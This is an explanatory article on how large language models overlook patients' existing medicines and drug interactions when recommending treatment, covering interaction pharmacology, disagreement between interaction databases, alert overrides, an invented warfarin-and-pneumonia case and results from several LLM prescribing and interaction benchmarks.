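# How language models miss a patient's existing medicines and drug interactions when they recommend treatment

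## How a new drug can clash with one the patient already takes

A large language model (LLM) is an AI system that learns from large amounts of text and writes responses to questions and instructions. Doctors and patients now ask LLMs medical questions, including which drug to start. A safe answer depends on the patient's current medication list, which covers everything the patient takes, including prescriptions from other clinicians, over-the-counter drugs and supplements. A medication omission is a treatment recommendation that doesn't account for a drug the patient already takes. The usual danger is a drug-drug interaction, in which one drug changes another's effect or blood level.

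Medication errors caused great harm before LLMs took any part in prescribing. *A Real-World Evaluation of LLM Medication Safety Reviews in NHS Primary Care* (Normand, Borsi and colleagues, 2025) cites a World Health Organization estimate that these errors cost about $42 billion a year worldwide. It also reports that preventable medication harm affects around 5% of patients, and that more than a quarter of these events are severe or life-threatening. For Britain's National Health Service (NHS), it gives a range of 1,700 to 22,000 deaths a year. The upper figure is thirteen times the lower, so the range is better treated as a rough modelled estimate than as a count. *Enhancing Medication Safety with LLMs* (De Vito, Ferrucci and Angelakis, 2025) puts the number of errors in England at about 237 million a year, 28% of which carry significant clinical risk. These figures cover all kinds of medication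 error, including wrong doses as well as drug interactions. The one figure that De Vito and colleagues give for interactions alone is from the US, where they account for 18% of spending on adverse drug reactions.

### Blood levels and added effects

The liver breaks down many drugs with enzymes of the cytochrome P450 (CYP) family. Some drugs block (inhibit) one of these enzymes, which raises the levels of other drugs that the enzyme clears. Others make the liver produce more of the enzyme, which lowers those levels. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) publishes a table of such drugs with numerical cut-offs. A strong inhibitor raises exposure to a sensitive drug (the area under the curve of its blood concentration over time) at least fivefold, a moderate inhibitor two- to fivefold, and a weak one by a factor of 1.25 to 2.

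The antibiotic clarithromycin strongly inhibits the enzyme CYP3A, and the cholesterol drug simvastatin is one of the sensitive drugs that CYP3A clears. A patient on simvastatin who starts clarithromycin for a chest infection can therefore get five times the usual exposure from the same dose, and high levels of simvastatin can break down muscle. Inducers have the opposite effect, and a strong one cuts exposure by 80% or more. FDA's table lists St John's wort, a herbal remedy sold in supermarkets, as a strong inducer of CYP3A. CYP3A also clears tacrolimus, which keeps a transplant patient's body from rejecting the new organ, so a patient who adds St John's wort could lose most of that protection.

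Other interactions don't change blood levels. Two drugs with similar effects have a stronger effect together. An opioid and a sleeping pill both sedate, for example, and warfarin and aspirin both make bleeding more likely. The antibiotic levofloxacin and amiodarone, a drug for irregular heartbeat, can both lengthen the QT interval, the part of the heartbeat on an electrocardiogram in which the main chambers contract and recover. An interval that grows too long can set off a fatal arrhythmia. FDA's official label, *LEVAQUIN (levofloxacin) tablets, for oral use* (2018), warns against using levofloxacin in patients on amiodarone. A patient on amiodarone can also have a different kind of interaction if prescribed warfarin, because the enzyme table lists amiodarone as a moderate inhibitor of CYP2C9, which clears warfarin.

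A few interactions happen before the drug reaches the blood. Antacids, iron tablets and multivitamins with zinc bind levofloxacin in the gut and can leave too little of it to treat the infection, so the label instructions are to take them at least two hours apart from levofloxacin. Few patients would think to mention a multivitamin as a medicine.

### How serious is serious

Most drug interactions do not rule out taking the two drugs together. *Drug Interaction Information in Human Prescription Drug and Biological Product Labeling* (2024), FDA's draft guidance for companies that write drug labels, sets out four possible instructions. The combination may be contraindicated because the risk clearly outweighs any benefit, or prescribers may have to avoid it in general, change a dose or its timing, or monitor the patient more closely. FDA asks for these instructions to be precise. For a patient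 on warfarin, "monitor INR" (international normalized ratio, a measure of how slowly the blood clots) gives a prescriber very little guidance, because everyone on warfarin already has regular INR tests. A label is more useful if it states how much sooner or more often to test.

Commercial databases grade interactions on their own scales. The grades below follow the definitions given for Micromedex in *Potential drug–drug interactions of frequently prescribed medications in long COVID*, for Lexicomp and Drugs.com in *Retrospective cohort observation on psychotropic drug-drug interaction and identification utility*, and for Medscape in *Potentially Clinically Relevant Drug–Drug Interactions in Oncology Patients Receiving Chronic Opioid Therapy*.

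| Database | Grades, gravest first |
|---|---|
| Micromedex | contraindicated; major; moderate; minor |
| Lexicomp | X (avoid combination); D (consider changing therapy); C (monitor); B (no action needed); A (no known interaction) |
| Medscape | contraindicated; serious, use alternative; significant; minor |
| Drugs.com | major; moderate; minor |

Drug interaction databases use different severity scales. On Drugs.com, "moderate" means that prescribers should usually avoid the combination, while Lexicomp's middle grade, C, means that the benefit usually outweighs the risk and monitoring is enough. The databases also disagree about individual drug pairs. In *Screening for Potential Drug–Drug Interactions in Patients Receiving Anticoagulant Therapy*, a 2026 comparison of Micromedex, Lexicomp and Drugs.com, severity ratings differed significantly between any two databases, and overall agreement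 was only moderate. Ratings of the quality of the evidence did not differ, so the editors seem to judge the science similarly but disagree about what a doctor should do about it. *A comparison of five different drug-drug interaction checkers*, which covers a common class of antidepressants, reports low agreement even on which interactions exist, with Drugs.com listing the most and Micromedex the fewest. Marking an LLM's answers against a single database therefore builds that database's judgments into the score.

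### Why long lists are dangerous

A patient who takes n drugs has n(n−1)/2 pairs of drugs, so eight drugs make 28 pairs. A ninth drug adds eight more, one with each drug the patient already takes, for a total of 36.

As an illustration, if 2% of drug pairs had a serious interaction and pairs were independent, a new drug would have a 4% chance of at least one serious clash in a patient who takes two others. In a patient who takes eight, the chance would be 1 − 0.98⁸, or about 15%. Real pairs are not independent, because a heart patient's drugs tend to act on the same few systems. Some harms also involve more than two drugs. An anti-inflammatory painkiller, a diuretic and an ACE inhibitor (a blood pressure drug) can together injure the kidneys in a way that isn't obvious from any single pair. Still, the risk clearly tends to rise with the number of drugs a patient takes, and the patients who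 take the most are usually the oldest and sickest.

Checking for interactions depends on having a correct list of the patient's medicines. Hospitals try to produce one through medication reconciliation, in which a pharmacist, nurse or doctor compares the family doctor's record, the pharmacy's dispensing history, the last discharge letter, the patient's own account and the bottles in the patient's bag. These sources rarely match. A drug that a cardiologist stopped may stay on the family doctor's list for months, and a specialist's new prescription may never be added to it. Over-the-counter drugs such as ibuprofen often go unrecorded.

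*Unintended Medication Discrepancies at the Time of Hospital Admission* (Cornish et al., 2005) compared thorough medication histories from 151 patients at a Canadian teaching hospital, each taking at least four regular prescription drugs, with their doctors' admission orders. It found at least one unintended discrepancy for 53.6% of the patients, and the most common was the omission of a drug that the patient regularly took. The reviewers thought that about 39% of the discrepancies could cause moderate to severe discomfort or make the patient's condition worse. Electronic records have spread since then, so the rate may well have changed, but an LLM that accurately reads a hospital's medication list will still reproduce any errors in it.

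### Interaction checkers and the alerts that doctors dismiss

The established safeguard is the interaction checker, rule-based software that uses a curated database of drug pairs. When a doctor selects a new drug, the software checks it against every other drug on the patient's list. If the database lists an interaction at or above a chosen grade, an alert interrupts the prescription. According to *Factors Influencing Health Care Professionals' Perceptions of Frequent Drug–Drug Interaction Alerts*, these alerts describe the interaction and its possible consequences, and often advise monitoring, changing the dose or stopping one of the drugs.

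The method checks the 36th pair as reliably as the first, but it cannot check a drug that is missing from the list. Nor does an empty result establish that two drugs are safe together. *Unveiling Drug-Drug Interactions in Dental Patients* points out that DrugBank, which holds more than 1.3 million interacting pairs, includes this caution in its "No interactions found" message. Researchers use checkers as alternatives to LLMs and to screen LLM output, so these limits apply in both cases.

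The better-known problem is that doctors often override the alerts. Van De Sijpe, Quintens and colleagues (2022), in *Overall performance of a drug–drug interaction clinical decision support system*, counted 38,409 alerts for very severe interactions at one large teaching hospital between 2019 and 2021. Prescribers overrode 88.2% of them. Alanazi, Alalawi and Aldosari (2023), in *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems*, counted 7,098 alerts at a Saudi hospital in 2020, of which physicians overrode 92.2%. De Vito and colleagues report override rates from 43.7% to 97% across different hospitals and kinds of alert.

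Doctors can override an alert without ignoring the danger, so these numbers don't mean that nine doctors in ten ignored one. In the Saudi hospital, the most common reason for an override was "will monitor as recommended" (33%), followed by "will adjust the dose as recommended" (27.1%). By their own account, the doctors behind most of the overrides meant to follow the advice, but the software gave them no better option for recording that. At the hospital that Van De Sijpe and colleagues studied, pharmacists reviewed some of the overrides and saw reason to recommend a change in only 3.2% of them. Almost half of all the alerts there came from one combination of two blood thinners. The software's checks covered too long a period and left out facts about the patient, such as a measured QT interval.

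Some overrides are still errors. *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* covers US primary care between 2009 and 2011. The researchers picked the 62 clinicians who overrode alerts most often and reviewed eight overrides from each. They judged 68.2% of these 496 overrides appropriate. The other 158 exposed patients to risks that included sharp falls in blood pressure, heart damage and serotonin syndrome, a dangerous excess of the brain chemical serotonin. Because the sample favours clinicians who override often, the appropriate share may be higher among all clinicians.

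Nearly every prescribing system includes a drug interaction checker, but it is uncertain whether these checkers help patients. A review of studies published up to the end of 2024, *Effect of electronic drug-drug interaction alerts on patient and clinician outcomes*, describes the benefit to patients as unproven.

### Four places where a model can fail

An LLM that recommends a new drug has to get through four steps, and each has its own way of going wrong.

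A missing list means that nobody gave the model the patient's current medications and the model did not ask for them. This is the default when patients type questions into a chatbot, since people describe their symptoms without mentioning the medicines they take. Medical knowledge does not help here, because the model cannot check for an interaction with a drug it doesn't know the patient is taking.

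A model can ignore a drug that is listed in its input. Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026) built *RxEval*, a prescribing test, from hospital records and found that even the strongest models overlooked facts that the record stated outright. In one example, the patient has pneumonia and a penicillin allergy. Amoxicillin-clavulanate would be a reasonable choice for pneumonia, and only the line about the allergy rules it out, so a model that misses that line gives an answer that still looks competent.

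A knowledge gap means that the model has taken account of both drugs but has not learned that they interact, or how seriously. This may be one of the less common failures. In the NHS medication reviews that Normand and colleagues examined, failures to reason about the patient's context outnumbered factual errors by six to one.

The last is the unstated warning, in which the model can identify the interaction when asked but does not mention it in its recommendation. The patient is no safer than if the model could not identify the interaction.

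All four failures produce the same output, a recommendation that doesn't mention the older drug. To tell them apart, an examiner has to check what information the model was given, then ask it what the patient takes and whether the two drugs interact. Even then the diagnosis may be wrong, because a question about the medication list directs the model back to that list. A model that overlooked warfarin the first time may now describe the interaction correctly, and the examiner will record the fault as an unstated warning when it was really an overlooked list. The distinction matters because a failure to ask about current medicines needs a different repair from a missing fact about warfarin.

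A separate error occurs when a model writes out a whole new regimen instead of adding one drug, and leaves out a medicine the patient still needs. Nothing in the text shows whether the omission was deliberate, so a nurse may think the drug should be stopped while the patient's daughter thinks it should continue. If the missing drug is a blood thinner, the patient may have a stroke. An interaction check on the new list cannot catch the omission, and it may find no problems only because the missing drug was not checked against the others. The only way to catch the omission is to compare the new list with the old one line by line and ask for a reason for every missing drug.

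### A man on warfarin with pneumonia

In an invented case, a 68-year-old man who weighs 75 kg has chronic kidney disease. His blood level of creatinine, a waste product that builds up when the kidneys work poorly, is 1.8 mg/dL. He takes warfarin because an irregular heartbeat puts him at risk of clots. He is allergic to penicillin, and he now has pneumonia. The allergy rules out amoxicillin, so levofloxacin is an obvious suggestion. Its FDA label lists 750 mg every 24 hours for five days as one standard course for pneumonia caught outside hospital.

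That dose is too high for his kidney function. Doctors commonly estimate creatinine clearance, the rate at which the kidneys clean the blood, with the Cockcroft-Gault formula, which for a man is (140 − age) × weight ÷ (72 × creatinine). His clearance is (140 − 68) × 75 ÷ (72 × 1.8), or about 42 mL per minute. For clearances between 20 and 49, the labeled interval is 48 hours, so he should get the same tablet half as often. The interval is longer because these patients clear the drug more slowly. In the label's data, total exposure after a single 500 mg tablet averaged 182 mcg·h/mL in patients with this degree of kidney impairment, against 48 in healthy men, and the drug's half-life was 27 hours instead of about 6.

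In healthy volunteers, levofloxacin and warfarin had no significant effect on each other's blood levels. But after levofloxacin came to market, doctors reported patients in whom it strengthened warfarin's effect, and some of them bled. The label therefore calls for close monitoring of the INR and of signs of bleeding. Pfizer's *Prescribing Information* for levofloxacin carries the same warning. Neither passage gives a mechanism. FDA's enzyme table lists warfarin under CYP2C9 and does not include levofloxacin, so a person or model reasoning from enzymes would miss the interaction unless they already knew about it.

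This case can go wrong at any of the four steps. The man may tell a chatbot about his cough, allergy and kidneys but not his warfarin, which he has taken for so long that he doesn't think to mention it. If the chatbot recommends levofloxacin without asking what else he takes, the problem is a missing list. A hospital model may instead receive his full record, with the allergy in capitals at the top and warfarin on the eleventh line of an old discharge letter. If the model avoids penicillin and halves the dosing frequency for his kidneys but doesn't account for the warfarin, it has overlooked the list. If it states that he takes warfarin but says levofloxacin is safe with it, the problem is a knowledge gap. Finally, a model may be able to describe the bleeding risk correctly when asked, but recommend "levofloxacin 750 mg every 48 hours for pneumonia" without mentioning that risk.

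Levofloxacin may still be the right drug for him. The label does not forbid the combination, and a good recommendation might well keep it, with the 48-hour interval, an INR test at the start and another within a few days, and a plain description of the bleeding that should send him to a doctor. The label's phrase "closely monitored" is rather vague by the standard of FDA's 2024 draft guidance. A model that copied it word for word would warn the doctor without specifying when to test.

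Small error rates at each step add up quickly. Suppose, using invented rates, that the model obtains the man's medication list 95% of the time, takes account of the warfarin in 90% of those cases, correctly recalls the interaction in 95% of the remaining cases, and states it in 90% of those. The chance that he gets the warning is then 0.95 × 0.90 × 0.95 × 0.90, or about 0.73. He would miss it about 27 times in 100, although no single step fails more than one time in ten. Adjusting his dose for his kidney function depends on a similar series of steps. If those steps succeeded at the same rates, independently of the first series, he would get both the right dosing interval and the right warning only 53 times in 100. If the model always recalled the interaction correctly and the other rates stayed the same, the chance of a warning would rise only from 0.73 to 0.77.

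## Tests that give the model a drug list and ask for interactions

The knowledge gap is the easiest of the four failures to isolate. Researchers give the model a list of drugs and ask whether they interact. The list is therefore present, the input contains little else to distract the model from it, and the model doesn't have to raise the interaction unprompted. A wrong answer usually means that the model lacks knowledge of the interaction or gets its severity wrong.

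The scores come in three forms. Sensitivity, also called recall, is the share of real interactions that the model finds. Specificity is the share of cases without an interaction that it leaves unflagged, and precision is the share of its flags that are correct. A model that flagged every pair of drugs would have perfect sensitivity and zero specificity, so high sensitivity alone doesn't show that a model can distinguish pairs that interact from pairs that don't.

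### From two drugs to six

*Large language models management of medications* (Henry, Xu and colleagues, summer 2025) tested OpenAI's GPT-4o five times on each of 83 lists of three to six drugs. Each list contained either one interaction or none, according to Lexicomp. On average, GPT-4o was right 54.7% of the time. A version that could run one web search was right 69.2% of the time, but the search helped only on lists with an interaction. On lists without one, the median score fell from 100% to 40%. GPT-4o is now an old model, so its score is mainly useful as a starting point.

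Much of the same team then built a larger test, reported in *Drug-drug interaction identification using large language models* (Blotske, Zhao and colleagues, 2025). They wrote 750 scenarios with grades from Lexicomp, and three pharmacists reviewed each one. The team tested GPT-4o-mini (a small OpenAI model), MedGemma-27B (Google's medical model) and Meta's LLaMA3-70B, running every question nine times.

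A third of the scenarios named two drugs and a proposed severity grade, and asked whether the grade was correct. Half of the proposed grades were wrong, so guessing would score 50%. The models scored 61.0%, 50.1% and 59.8%. The paper also reports a recall of 38.2% to 61.7% for this task, which is the share of correct grades that a model accepted. It doesn't measure how many interactions the model would find. The answers also varied between runs. Depending on the model, only 31% to 43% of the questions got a correct answer in all nine runs.

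The models did much better when they had to choose which of two drugs interacted with a third (81.5% to 86.6%, where guessing again gives 50%). In the remaining 250 scenarios, the models had to identify the single interacting pair in a list of four to six drugs. MedGemma did so 80.0% of the time, GPT-4o-mini 71.3% and LLaMA3 68.6%. Lists of that length contain 6 to 15 pairs, so these scores are far above chance. But the prompt stated that an interacting pair existed, so the task can't measure specificity.

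The paper gives conflicting figures for how often the models missed pairs in category X, which patients should generally not take together. The text says 24% to 30%, but the results table works out at 19.5% to 25.7%. The table's case counts suggest that the rows for categories D and X were swapped, which would make the range 15% to 28%. Even the lowest of these rates is too high for such pairs.

The misses that Blotske and colleagues name are not obscure:

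- enoxaparin, a blood thinner, with alteplase, which dissolves clots (bleeding)
- the antibiotic sulfamethoxazole-trimethoprim with the diuretic spironolactone (high potassium)
- dronedarone, a heart-rhythm drug, with the antibiotic azithromycin (a longer QT interval)
- the epilepsy drug phenytoin with the blood thinner apixaban, which then works less well

Blotske and colleagues expect that any of these would have led a hospital pharmacist to step in before treatment began.

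### Intensive care and a pharmacists' competition

*Evaluating a large language model (ChatGPT-5) for detecting potential drug–drug interactions* (Ceylan, Ekin and colleagues, 2026) tested the model on the medication lists of 101 intensive-care patients, collected at a Turkish hospital on one day in September 2025. The median list had eight drugs. The researchers asked ChatGPT-5 to report only major (D) or contraindicated (X) interactions and compared its answers with those of the interaction checker in UpToDate, a subscription reference for clinicians that uses the same letter grades as Lexicomp.

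The paper reports a sensitivity of 69.8% and a specificity of 52.4%, but these figures measure agreement about an interaction's grade, not how often ChatGPT-5 detected one. The researchers left out the 17 patients who had no D or X interaction in UpToDate, then counted grade D as "positive" and grade X as "negative" for the other 84. UpToDate had the same grade for 44 of ChatGPT-5's 63 D answers (69.8%) and 11 of its 21 X answers (52.4%). ChatGPT-5 matched the grade for 44 of the 54 patients with a D in UpToDate (81%), but only 11 of the 30 with an X (37%).

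The counts of individual alerts are more useful. ChatGPT-5 produced 726 alerts, all labelled major or contraindicated. UpToDate grades only 80 of those pairs D or X, a precision of 11%. It puts another 262 in category C (monitor) and 35 in B (no action), and doesn't list the remaining 349. ChatGPT-5 also missed 25 interactions in category D. If it missed no others graded D or X, it found 80 of 105, a sensitivity of about 76%. It raised at least one alert for each of the 17 patients who needed none by UpToDate's grades.

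Ceylan and colleagues suggest that the model graded too severely because it had no doses, kidney function or diagnoses. That seems unlikely to explain the gap, because UpToDate's checker worked from the same bare lists. The patient counts also need some caution, because the paper gives a median of zero UpToDate interactions per patient, which can't be right if 84 of 101 patients had at least one.

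Tayeb and colleagues found the same imbalance in a dental study that the Turkish team cites. On 500 standardized oral-surgery cases, ChatGPT-5 had a sensitivity of 98.0% for D and X interactions but a specificity of 56.7%.

Huang, Sun and Liu (2026), in *Performance of large language models in prescription review*, asked a less leading question. In April 2026, they gave five chatbots with internet access 100 prescriptions from the question bank of a Chinese national competition for pharmacists and asked them to list everything wrong with each one. The official answers contain 270 problems, of which only 33 are drug interactions.

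| Chatbot (version) | Interactions found, of 33 | All problems found, of 270 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen (qwen3.5-plus) | 24 (73%) | 153 (57%) |
| Kimi (kimi-k2) | 20 (61%) | 190 (70%) |
| DeepSeek (deepseek-chat) | 13 (39%) | 175 (65%) |
| Doubao (doubao-seed-2-0-pro) | 10 (30%) | 141 (52%) |
| ChatGPT (gpt-4o-mini) | 10 (30%) | 122 (45%) |

Each interaction is worth three percentage points, so small gaps in the middle column aren't meaningful. The "ChatGPT" here is the same small model that Blotske and colleagues tested, so its last place is weak evidence about OpenAI's better models. Still, Qwen came first on interactions but third overall, so a model that reviews prescriptions better overall isn't always better at finding interactions. The five chatbots were all right or all wrong on only 12 of the 33 interactions. For most of the other 21, whether a pharmacist got a warning would have depended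 on which chatbot the hospital used.

Huang and colleagues did not report specificity. Their answer key contains only problems, and they recorded the chatbots' extra findings but didn't score them. A chatbot could therefore have added invented interactions to every answer without lowering its score.

### Models from 2026

Few published tests of this kind use models released in 2026, and those that do are mostly small. *Do large language models differ in their pharmacology-related response quality* (Isleyen and Aydemir, 2026) put 36 questions on oral-surgery pharmacology to ChatGPT 5.3, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude 4.6 Sonnet, but interactions were only one of five topics. The latest version of *Open Foundation Models in Healthcare* (2025) includes OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, and two reviewers rated its interaction detection on 12 patient profiles. *ChatGPT as a Tool for Perioperative Safety* tested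 the slightly older GPT-5 on 40 invented surgical cases, many with only two or three drugs. None of these three designs can yield a reliable estimate of sensitivity.

*MedGuardBench* (Khosravi, Wen and colleagues, November 2026) is a much larger test, although it uses fairly small models that anyone can download. It gives models a patient profile and a prescription and asks for a verdict of safe or unsafe, with reasons from a list of 17 risks. Drug interactions are one of the two most common risks in the 5,001 scenarios. Claude wrote the scenarios from Drugs.com and DrugBank pages, and medical students reviewed about a tenth of them. About half of the safe cases contain something that looks dangerous but isn't.

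Without extra training, Alibaba's Qwen3-8B caught 95.8% of the unsafe prescriptions but also wrongly flagged 47.7% of the safe ones. The larger Qwen3-14B caught 83.2% and wrongly flagged 15.0%, and Meta's much larger Llama-3.3-70B caught 88.1% and wrongly flagged 33.4%. Removing the patient profile hardly changed the untrained models' accuracy, which suggests that many of their verdicts depended more on the wording of the prescription than on the patient's other medicines. Khosravi and colleagues then trained Qwen3-14B to write out a check of each risk before its verdict. When tested on drugs that were not in its training set, the trained model caught 96.0% of unsafe prescriptions and wrongly flagged only 7.2% of safe ones.

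### Which database supplies the answers

Nearly all of these scores depend on an interaction database, and databases disagree enough to change the scores a great deal. *Screening for Potential Drug–Drug Interactions in Patients Receiving Anticoagulant Therapy* checked 130 prescriptions from a hospital in the United Arab Emirates against Micromedex, Lexicomp and Drugs.com. Together, the three databases listed 1,143 interacting pairs, of which only 107 (9.4%) appeared in all three and 799 (69.9%) appeared in just one.

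An LLM that had memorized Micromedex perfectly would still score poorly if a researcher marked it against Lexicomp. Micromedex lists 414 of the pairs and Lexicomp lists 582, with 235 in common, so the LLM would have a sensitivity of 40% (235/582) and a precision of 57% (235/414). An LLM that had memorized Drugs.com would have a sensitivity of 29% and a precision of 28%. Readers would conclude from these scores that the model knew very little about drug interactions, even though it had reproduced a standard reference exactly.

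Some of ChatGPT-5's 349 unlisted alerts from intensive care, which made up 48% of its total, may be interactions that another respectable source would support. In the Emirates prescriptions, Lexicomp doesn't list 43% of the pairs in Micromedex or 72% of those in Drugs.com. It is much harder to defend ChatGPT-5's rating of all 349 as major or contraindicated.

Severity ratings vary between databases as much as coverage does. On the same 130 prescriptions, Micromedex reported 343 major interactions, Drugs.com 114 and Lexicomp 64. Apixaban with the painkiller diclofenac is major in Micromedex, moderate in Drugs.com and minor in Lexicomp. *An Assessment of Different Decision Support Software*, which reports poor agreement between Medscape and Lexicomp for kidney patients, attributes such differences to differing source material, rating criteria and ideas of acceptable risk. Some drugs are also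 missing from databases. *Concomitant Administration of Psychotropic and Prostate Cancer Drugs* reports that Drugs.com did not index 43 psychiatric drugs. If a test used Drugs.com as its answer key, a correct warning about any of these drugs would count as a false alarm.

Blotske and colleagues took the correct answers for their test from Lexicomp. They write that rule-based software has 100% performance at finding interactions, but software can hardly score lower against its own database. Micromedex's software would probably have lost many marks on their test. A fairer answer key would combine several databases or have a panel of pharmacists settle the disputed drug pairs, as Ceylan and colleagues recommend for future work.

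### Why good specificity still means many false alarms

Most pairs of drugs on a patient's list are not dangerous together. If p is the share of pairs that are serious, then

precision = (sensitivity × p) ÷ (sensitivity × p + (1 − specificity) × (1 − p)).

When p is small, the false alarms from the many harmless pairs swamp the true alarms from the few serious ones.

The Emirates prescriptions give realistic values for p. They averaged nine drugs, which make 36 pairs, but the number of drugs varied widely and the longest lists raise the average to an estimated 47 pairs per prescription, or roughly 6,100 in all. The 64 major interactions in Lexicomp are then about 1% of pairs, and the 343 in Micromedex are nearly 6%. The table applies these shares to 10,000 pairs and a hypothetical model with 95% sensitivity and specificity.

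| Source of the "major" grade | Serious pairs | True alarms | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexicomp | 105 | 100 | 495 | 17% |
| Drugs.com | 188 | 179 | 491 | 27% |
| Micromedex | 564 | 536 | 472 | 53% |

Judged against Lexicomp, five in six alarms would be false. A patient on nine drugs would get about 1.8 false alarms on average, and only about one such patient in three would get a true one. Even at 99% specificity, half of the alarms would be false. The model is the same in every row, so its precision varies from 17% to 53% only because of the choice of database.

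This problem is hard to see in test sets with a high proportion of unsafe cases. In MedGuardBench, 53% of the scenarios are unsafe, so the same hypothetical model would have a precision of 96%.

The intensive-care patients' lists imply about 3,350 drug pairs, of which UpToDate rates about 105 as D or X. ChatGPT-5 flagged 646 of the other 3,245 or so, which gives an estimated specificity of about 80% per pair. That still meant more than six unsupported alarms per patient. Doctors already override most alerts from ordinary checkers and would have little reason to read these more carefully.

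### How much of the gap is left

Language models may know nearly all drug interactions, or they may know the best-known pairs well and the rest badly. The evidence for the first view is a sensitivity of 98.0% on dental cases, and that the weak scores come mostly from small or old models. *Deep learning and generative AI for medical imaging and clinical decision support* (Babu, Nehemiah and colleagues, 2026) describes LLMs as promising for medication-safety checks, but lists slow uptake of new guidelines among the weaknesses of models adapted to medicine.

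The best evidence on less familiar pairs comes from *ColdDDI* (Liang, Wu and colleagues, 2026). The researchers took 565,731 interacting pairs from DrugBank, held out every pair that involved certain drugs, and fine-tuned LLMs on the rest. They then tested the models on pairs in which both drugs were new. A fine-tuned model with a billion parameters, which is tiny by current standards, found 89% to 93% of the interactions for which DrugBank records a shared enzyme, transporter or target that could explain the effect. It found only 40% to 62% of the interactions with no such recorded link, which make up about two thirds of the total. Levofloxacin with warfarin is a similar case, since the label gives no mechanism for the interaction.

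Without fine-tuning, open-weight models of up to 14 billion parameters did little better than chance on the same pairs. Some of the test's "non-interacting" pairs may in fact interact, because the label means only that DrugBank doesn't record an interaction. Liang and colleagues also found that recall was no better for older drugs, which counts against the idea that a drug's newness is the main problem. But their copy of DrugBank dates from January 2025, so they couldn't test interactions that researchers described later.

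*LABEL* (2026) suggests why a drug's contraindications might be harder for models to learn than its uses. It covers five sizes of Alibaba's older Qwen2.5 model, from 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, on five-choice questions where guessing scores 20%. Accuracy on uses rose from 31.5% in the smallest model to about 50% in the two largest, while accuracy on contraindications stayed between 22% and 27% at every size. Wikipedia mentions 101 of the 600 uses in the test but only 40 of the 600 contraindications, so a model trained on such text is exposed to contraindications less often. Contraindications are not the same as drug interactions, however. The models behind today's leading chatbots are also far larger, so accuracy on contraindications may not stay flat at their size.

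The strongest models can probably identify most textbook drug interactions. The evidence that they can identify the rest is much weaker, because these tests either use small models or contain few rare pairs. A model has to look up any interaction first reported after its training data ended, and GPT-4o's results with web search suggest that looking things up can cause false alarms. A convincing test would use a current model, recent changes to drug labels, and pairs that pharmacists had confirmed as harmless.

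### A question that gives the answer away

Even a perfect score on such a test wouldn't show whether the model warns anyone in practice, because the model is told to look for interactions. Ceylan and colleagues told ChatGPT-5 to act as a clinical pharmacologist and explicitly asked it for interactions. For their longer drug lists, Blotske and colleagues asked which two drugs interact, which also reveals that there is an interaction to find. The man with pneumonia would ask only what to take for his chest. *RxSafeBench* (2025) instead tested whether models choose the right drug after a simulated consultation, and GPT-4, now an old model, did so in only 30% of the interaction cases.

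## Prescribing tests with the patient's medicines in the record

In a prescribing test, the model receives a patient's record, including current medicines, and has to choose a treatment without being prompted about interactions. If it picks a drug that interacts badly with one in the record, the cause can't be that it wasn't given the medicine list. The model may have overlooked the existing medicine, not known about the interaction, or known about it and not mentioned it. The answer format limits which of these failures a test can detect. Multiple-choice questions can show that the model chose a dangerous drug, but they leave no room for a warning. Free-text answers do, but someone then has to judge whether the warning is adequate.

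### How RxEval builds a question

RxEval (May 2026) is the most detailed of these tests. Chen and colleagues built its 1,547 questions from MIMIC-IV, a research database of anonymized records from a US hospital. Each question covers a moment in a hospital stay when a doctor wrote new orders, and the model must choose the drugs and their doses and routes (such as by mouth or into a vein).

The input consists of a patient profile and a timeline of the hospital stay. The profile covers the time before admission and includes past illnesses, allergies and home medicines, which GPT-5 extracted from the doctors' notes. The timeline lists the drug orders, lab results, procedures and scans so far. The median question is 3,111 tokens long (a token is a word or a piece of one), about 13 times the length of a question in MedQA, a widely used set of medical exam questions. A few are longer than 100,000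 tokens.

The right answers are the drugs that the doctor actually ordered. GPT-5 models produced the wrong ones in four steps:

1. A model explains each real order as a chain of reasoning from facts in the record. In one chain for levofloxacin, a scan shows pneumonia, a penicillin allergy rules out the usual antibiotics, and failing kidneys call for an adjusted dose.
2. A second check confirms that the record contains every fact in the chain and that the conclusions follow.
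3. A model then alters a step, by ignoring a fact or changing what follows from it, and prescribes from the altered chain. Without the allergy, the chain leads to amoxicillin-clavulanate.
4. A last check discards any option that the record doesn't rule out, and any that would be wrong for everyone. Nitrofurantoin fails because it doesn't treat pneumonia in any patient.

Each question mixes five of these wrong options with the real orders. The average question has seven options, two of them right, and the model isn't told how many to select. A physician reviewed 95 of the wrong options and judged 92 clearly inappropriate and three debatable.

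This design is well suited to testing whether a model overlooks the patient's medicine list, because each wrong option would be a sensible drug for a patient with a slightly different record. The answer key is less reliable, because a doctor's order counts as right even if the doctor overlooked something. A GPT-5 model checked that each order made medical sense, but the physician reviewed only the wrong options.

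### What the models scored

The main measure is F1, which combines precision and recall, both counted here in drug options.

F1 = (2 × precision × recall) ÷ (precision + recall)

Suppose the doctor ordered four drugs, and the model selects three of them plus one wrong option. Precision and recall are both 3/4, so F1 is 0.75. Under exact match, a stricter measure, only a perfect selection is correct, so the same answer scores zero.

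Chen and colleagues tested 16 models, six of which are in the table. The percentages are averages over all questions, so F1 can't be calculated exactly from the two columns before it.

| Model | Precision | Recall | F1 | Exact match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76.5 | 84.6 | 77.1 | 46.1 |
| GPT-5.4 | 79.2 | 70.3 | 71.9 | 47.9 |
| GPT-5 | 80.4 | 69.0 | 71.8 | 48.7 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 74.2 | 75.3 | 71.7 | 40.0 |
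| GPT-4o | 57.9 | 68.3 | 58.9 | 21.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 36.7 | 71.5 | 45.2 | 1.4 |
| Random guessing | 26.7 | 50.0 | 31.3 | 1.1 |

No model selects the full set of orders even half the time, but this is a strict measure because one wrong choice makes the whole answer wrong. A model that judged each of seven options independently with 90% accuracy would get the whole question right 48% of the time (0.9⁷). GPT-5's exact match is 69.2% on questions with one right answer and 6.0% on those with seven or more.

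F1 also gives equal weight to missing right drugs and adding wrong ones. Gemini 3.1 Pro finds more of the right drugs, while GPT-5 adds slightly fewer wrong ones despite its lower F1. Wrong additions are the greater concern for a patient whose other medicines make a new drug dangerous.

Lack of medical knowledge doesn't explain most of the errors. All eight commercial models tested score above 89% on MedQA, including GPT-4o, which has an F1 of only 58.9 on this test. Extra training on medical text added at most 2.2 points over a comparable general model.

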